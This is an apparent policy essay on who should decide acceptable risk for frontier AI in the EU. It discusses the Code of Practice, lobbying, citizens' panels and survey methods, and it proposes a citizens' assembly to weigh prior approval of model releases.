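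An agent that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software without waiting for a human is highly autonomous, and a bad repair could shut down an intensive care unit. But criminals with similar tools may attack the same hospital next week. The advisers' criteria rightly call for stronger testing, but they don't specify whether the hospital should test for three days or three months while it remains exposed. In the case of the invented rule, the statement would also support stricter tests for the most dangerous deployments, but it doesn't establish whether they are worth EUR 2 billion a year at a chance of 0.05%. It works well for easy cases, but in hard ones someone still has to decide how much danger to accept and for what benefit.

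## Who decides which risks are acceptable

Estimating a danger and deciding whether to accept it are separate tasks. Suppose testers find that a new model lets a moderately skilled criminal break into a hospital network in two attempts out of ten. Only people who know how to test models can check that figure. But whether Europeans should accept the risk in return for better medical software is a value judgement, and an engineer has no more authority to make it than a nurse or a patient. The judges in Pfizer's case likewise held in 2002 that scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for exercising public authority, so the EU institutions had to choose the level of protection themselves.

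In practice the two tasks overlap a little. One tester may report a model's average score and another its best score in ten attempts, depending partly on how cautious each wants to be. Experts can deal with this by publishing both figures.

### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

The developer of a frontier model on the EU market makes the first value judgement about which risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to explaining how they will "determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". For each main risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company then justifies its use of the tiers and adds a safety margin, for instance because tests may underestimate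 what the model can do. If the risk fails these criteria, Measure 4.2 commits the company to reducing it before going further.

Suppose two companies test similar models on the same 100 hacking tasks. One sets its limit at 50 solved tasks and the other at 80. If both models solve 60 tasks, the first company has to add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release its model. Both companies have followed their own criteria, and the outcomes differ because the second company tolerates more danger.

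The AI Office receives each company's full framework within five business days of its confirmation, and later a detailed justification for each model. The public sees less, since the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* states this requirement without the condition. A company must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but it does not have to allow such influence. The Code lists surveys and community consultations among the ways to learn how models affect people, but it gives those people no part in setting the criteria.

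Critics object that companies are now making a public choice from which they profit. The citizens' movement Eumans, writing in Eunews, complains that a handful of companies and two governments set almost all the terms on which AI develops. The Court of Justice expressed a similar idea in the 1958 *Meroni* case, when it held that an EU institution may give outside bodies clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion over policy. The Code probably doesn't break this rule, because it is voluntary and the Commission keeps its powers. But the underlying principle, that whoever makes policy should answer for it, also applies to decisions about acceptable risk.

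Defenders of the Code reply that the law sets the limits and can correct the companies. Signatories must always examine the four risks the Code names. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could reject the limit of 80 tasks as too lax. If the whole Code proved inadequate, the Commission could replace it with common rules. AI Frontiers adds that a company that fixes its tiers in advance will find it harder to loosen them when a release is near, although it can still revise its framework if it records the reasons.

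The reply is right about the law, but it works only if officials have time to read and challenge every framework. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter recommended a safety unit of 100 people, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the AI Office has about 40. Even with 100, civil servants would be making the correction, and Parliament and the Council have never said how much systemic risk is too much.

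### Three kinds of legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons why people might accept a decision as legitimate. The decision may follow from what citizens want (participation), or it may solve their problems (results). Vivien Schmidt, an American political scientist, added a third reason, the quality of the procedure that leads from participation to results. This depends on whether the procedure is open, whether those in charge have to account for it, and whether they hear the people affected. A central bank, for example, relies mostly on results and procedure because citizens don't vote on interest rates.

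Results are a poor basis for the legitimacy of rules meant to prevent rare disasters. Citizens can see whether a central bank has kept prices stable, but after ten years without a catastrophe, they could not tell whether a rule on frontier models had prevented one or had been unnecessary. The legitimacy of decisions about these models therefore needs to rest more on participation and procedure than it does for most technical regulation.

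### Elections, consultations and lobbying

Elections are the broadest form of participation. About 51% of eligible voters took part in the European elections of June 2024, and governments in the Council also answer to national voters. But a single vote covers every subject from farming to defence, and hardly anyone can have used theirs to express a view on prior approval for AI models. Members of Parliament also depend on others for technical knowledge. The resolution of 12 November proposed a European Parliament AI observatory to help committees evaluate AI laws after they take effect, The Brussels Times reports. Parliament wants it to be budget-neutral, so its staff would have to come from elsewhere.

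Before proposing an important law, the Commission normally consults the public and prepares an impact assessment, which compares the costs and benefits of several options. It received 1,215 contributions to its 2020 consultation on AI, and published an assessment with the proposed AI Act in 2021. The procedure is reasonable, though the contributors selected themselves. But the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations, so the duties for frontier models never went through the Commission's usual comparison of options.

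The Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus more quickly. It held a four-week call for evidence and published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. It argued that the changes were targeted and technical, and left no real alternatives to compare. The approaching August 2026 deadline partly supports this argument, but leaving job applicants without the Act's protection for another sixteen months is more than a technical change. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared other urgent proposals, including an earlier omnibus on sustainability rules. A new duty for frontier developers would be harder to defend if the Commission again skipped the full impact assessment.

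Companies have far more means to follow these procedures than most citizens do. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl counted EUR 151 million a year in declared lobbying spending by the digital industry, a third more than in 2023. They estimated that this money paid for about 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. These figures don't show whether the lobbying worked, and both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. Documents published by *Time* in 2023 show that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to classify general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. The final Act doesn't classify them that way, but other companies and several governments had wanted the same thing. The industry also lost an important argument when legislators adopted binding rules for models.

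### How the Code came about

*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and public authorities contributed to the Code, commenting on successive drafts. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the text. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wrote the safety chapter.

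The procedure was unusually open for a technical document, but it gave providers a channel that other participants lacked. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited feedback through a survey, working groups and workshops for providers. The workshops served a practical purpose, since only providers know in detail how they test their models. Providers also had bargaining power, because a voluntary code that no leading company signed would have been useless.

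The thousand participants put themselves forward and did not vote on the result, so their number is weak evidence of broad participation. The experts weighed the comments and made what they call "difficult trade-offs". They may be right that the chapter is the best framework of its kind in the world, but they are judging their own work.

### The AI Act's advisory bodies

Three bodies advise on how the Commission applies the Act. One of them, the AI Board, gives elected governments an indirect voice because the member states sit on it. Uuk reports that the Board met for the tenth time on 18 November 2026 and discussed topics including AI literacy, market surveillance and prohibited practices. It also adopted rules for electing a chair to a two-year term.

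The Scientific Panel's expertise and independence make it well suited to estimating danger, but under the reasoning in Pfizer's case, it should not decide how much danger to accept.

The Advisory Forum brings together industry, small companies, civil society and academics, and the Act requires it to balance commercial and other interests. On 16 November its members elected one co-chair from each side: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. The forum discussed advising on AI companions or AI agents. It could usefully comment on companies' risk criteria, but balancing organised interests can still leave out people who belong to no organisation.

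All three bodies improve the procedure. None of them can set the acceptable level of risk.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly tries to find out what ordinary people would think if they had the time and information to consider a question properly. It usually has five steps:

1. The organisers invite people at random, then choose a group from those who accept that resembles the population in age, sex, region and education.
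2. The participants receive balanced evidence and question experts who disagree with each other.
3. They discuss the question in small groups with trained moderators.
4. They write recommendations and vote on them.
5. The authority that commissioned the assembly replies in public, saying what it will do and why it rejects the rest.

A deliberative poll replaces the recommendations with a questionnaire that participants answer before and after the discussion. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. He and his colleagues have often found substantial changes in average opinion and gains in knowledge. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Tomorrow's Europe* (2007) describes the first EU-wide poll of this kind. In 2023 Meta and Stanford used the method to ask 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the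 United States how AI chatbots should behave, but Meta was both an organiser of the poll and the developer of the product.

### The Belgian panel of 2024

The most detailed European example concerning AI is a citizens' panel held during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. The organisers wrote to 16,200 people, received 1,170 replies and chose 60 participants, according to *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, the 2024 report that the Belgian Presidency published on the panel. The panel met in Brussels on three weekends between February and April. Each participant received EUR 320, and only three dropped out. The participants tried 15 AI applications, questioned experts and agreed on nine key messages.

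The participants' opinions changed considerably. On a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), the average answers were:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The organisers warn against applying these figures to other Belgians. The panel deliberately included many young people, and 93% of those invited never replied. Differences in willingness to reply can distort a panel considerably. If half the population likes AI and is twice as likely as the rest to accept an invitation, two-thirds of the volunteers will like AI. Choosing the right mix of ages and regions corrects this only in part. The organisers did not select by attitude to AI, although a question on the reply form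 would have made that possible.

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) suggests that the growing trust may reflect the choice of speakers as much as better knowledge. Petit and Oleart observed the panel and found that most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing. When the organisers thought that participants had become too critical, they changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

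Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was "citizenwashing", a way to make existing policy look as if it had public support. Their observations are specific and worrying, but the panel's report does not read like a simple endorsement of that policy. The participants warned that a few mostly non-European companies held too much power, which could endanger democracy, and suggested a tax on robots to pay for training. In *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, a press release from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, the organisers acknowledged "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the AI Act.

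The panel had no visible effect on the Act, whose text the institutions had agreed on in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. Democracy Technologies (2024) explains that the organisers did not intend participants to debate a particular law. Officials promised to pass the messages on, and AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* quotes Commission Vice-President Dubravka Šuica as saying that nobody should be left behind. These responses fall well short of the reasoned reply in the fifth step.

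### Later panels

Forty randomly selected people from French-speaking Switzerland, which is outside the EU, discussed AI for four days in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents their 20 proposals and a survey of 734 residents. The proposals focus on privacy, transparency and human control.

A larger EU panel, of about 150 people from all 27 member states, ended on 22 November 2026 after three months of work on the resilience of democracy, with AI as one of several subjects. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the panel gave Virkkunen 23 recommendations, which the Commission says will inform its work on democratic resilience. The recommendations on technology concern reliable information, safe online spaces and media literacy, according to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun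 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*. It is too early to tell what the Commission will adopt.

Neither panel addressed how much delay or cost people would accept for a lower chance of disaster, which is the question that matters most for frontier models.

### Surveys and the wording of questions

Ordinary surveys are cheaper and reach more people. If a sample is truly random and opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error is about

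1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of respondents. This gives 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, 8 for 150 and 13 for 60. A panel as small as Belgium's can therefore reveal people's reasons, but it is a poor guide to how many Europeans share them.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people in seven countries and found that majorities strongly supported regulating AI. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international cooperation to national rules, though the strength of these preferences varied between countries. If public opinion should count, these results are evidence against leaving safety to developers. They do not settle how strict the rules should be, because someone can prefer safety in general and still reject a two-month wait for a new medical tool.

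Many surveys do not mention cost. In a Eurobarometer survey (the EU's regular opinion poll) published in 2025, 84% of respondents said that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Few people would be likely to disagree, since the alternative is careless management. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 85% of EU citizens want digital infrastructure under European control. That figure might well be lower if the question mentioned the cost.

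Even small differences in wording can affect survey answers. In a 1941 American experiment, 54% of respondents wanted to "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75% did not want to "allow" them. The two answers have the same practical effect, but forbidding sounds harsher. A survey on frontier AI could produce a similar gap if it asked one group whether the EU should *ban* the sale of unapproved models and another whether it should *allow* it. Pollsters can measure the gap by giving each version to a random half of the sample.

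### Objections to asking citizens

Some critics consider citizens' assemblies too slow. That is a fair objection to consulting an assembly about each new model, but it matters much less for a general rule. The Belgian panel took about two months from its first weekend to its last, a small fraction of the time the AI Act took.

Others consider the subject too technical for citizens. One Belgian participant abstained from a vote because he felt unable to follow the debate, and others said they knew too little about the economy. But citizens need not understand how a model works to decide whether doubt about its risks should delay its sale, just as jurors need not be chemists to hear a poisoning case. They do need to know where experts agree and disagree. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) consulted 29 European AI experts in two rounds designed to bring out disagreement about matters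 such as AI's risks. Citizens would benefit from seeing a similar exercise before they deliberate.

Organisers' power to frame the discussion is a more serious problem. In Belgium, worry about AI fell during the panel. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found the reverse at Harvard University, where 89 audience members' average estimate of the danger that AI poses to humanity's existence rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The two groups are not comparable, because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend and was already worried. Still, the results suggest that opinion can move in either direction depending on who speaks. An assembly on frontier AI should let supporters and opponents of regulation each choose some of the speakers, and publish the list before the first session.

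Assemblies of Europeans also leave out people elsewhere whom a European decision may harm, for instance if a developer in Paris publishes a dangerous model's parameters. The Living Library's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* lists possible remedies, including linked discussions around the world. Future generations cannot take part, but an assembly on AI could appoint someone to argue for them. The Commission has held a citizens' panel on fairness between generations, which DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens' Assemblies Work* mentions as an example of multilingual discussion. Parliaments leave out the same people, so this is a reason to improve assemblies rather than to prefer elections alone.

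An assembly without power, as in Belgium, may waste its members' time. But the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies power, because everyone else must then defer blindly to a few people they did not elect. Petit and Oleart quote her remark that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". Ireland gave its assembly influence but left the final decision to voters. An assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and 66% of voters accepted the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. The EU cannot hold a binding referendum, but it can leave the final decision to elected legislators and require them to respond to the assembly.

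### A design for one decision

A good question for such an assembly would be whether developers should need an authority's approval before they release their most capable models in the EU, because the answer depends on who should bear the consequences when a model's safety is in doubt. The work could be divided as follows.

| Step | Who does it | What they produce | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the question | Parliament, the Council and the Commission | An agreed question and a promise to reply | One month |
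| Estimate | The Scientific Panel, with outside experts who disagree | Ranges for the danger, the effect of approval and the cost of delay | Three months |
| Judge | 200 randomly selected citizens from all member states | Votes on which costs and doubts are acceptable, with reasons | Three months |
| Decide | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | A law, or a reasoned refusal | Three months for the reply, longer for a law |
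| Apply | The AI Office | A decision on each model | Weeks per model |

The Scientific Panel could start from *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which reports a survey of specialists on outside audits before release. Depending on the type of risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that audits would reduce it effectively, and 98% thought them technically feasible. The panel would still have to estimate how much more safety a power to refuse approval would provide, and how long approval would take. Where its members disagreed, they would publish the range of their estimates.

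Suppose approval has the same effects as the invented rule for frontier developers. It costs EUR 2 billion a year, or about EUR 4.40 for each EU resident, delays some medical tools by two months and halves the chance of a disaster. The experts put that chance, without approval, somewhere between 0.01% and 0.2% a year. The citizens would then vote on three questions:

- Is the delay acceptable if the chance of disaster is near the top of the range, and if it is near the bottom?
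- If experts cannot agree whether a particular model is safe, should it go on sale or wait?
- Should the answer be stricter when a developer wants to publish the model's parameters?

The second question is the most important because it is where prior approval differs most from current law. A vote by the citizens of 130 to 70 that such models should wait would mean 65% support, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the panel were a random sample. A survey of several thousand people, using two wordings, could test whether the wider public agreed.

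The legislators would have to turn that answer into a rule an authority can apply. They might forbid the sale of models above a certain level of hacking skill until the AI Office has accepted the developer's safety case, and give the office eight weeks to decide. They could also reject the assembly's advice, perhaps because they thought an audit would achieve nearly as much at a lower cost. They would then have to say so publicly and defend the decision at the next election.

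Developers would still supply most of the evidence, but they would no longer choose the level of risk for these models. The experts' estimates would need updating at least once a year as models improve. People's views about who should bear the uncertainty probably change more slowly, so the law could provide for a new assembly every five years.
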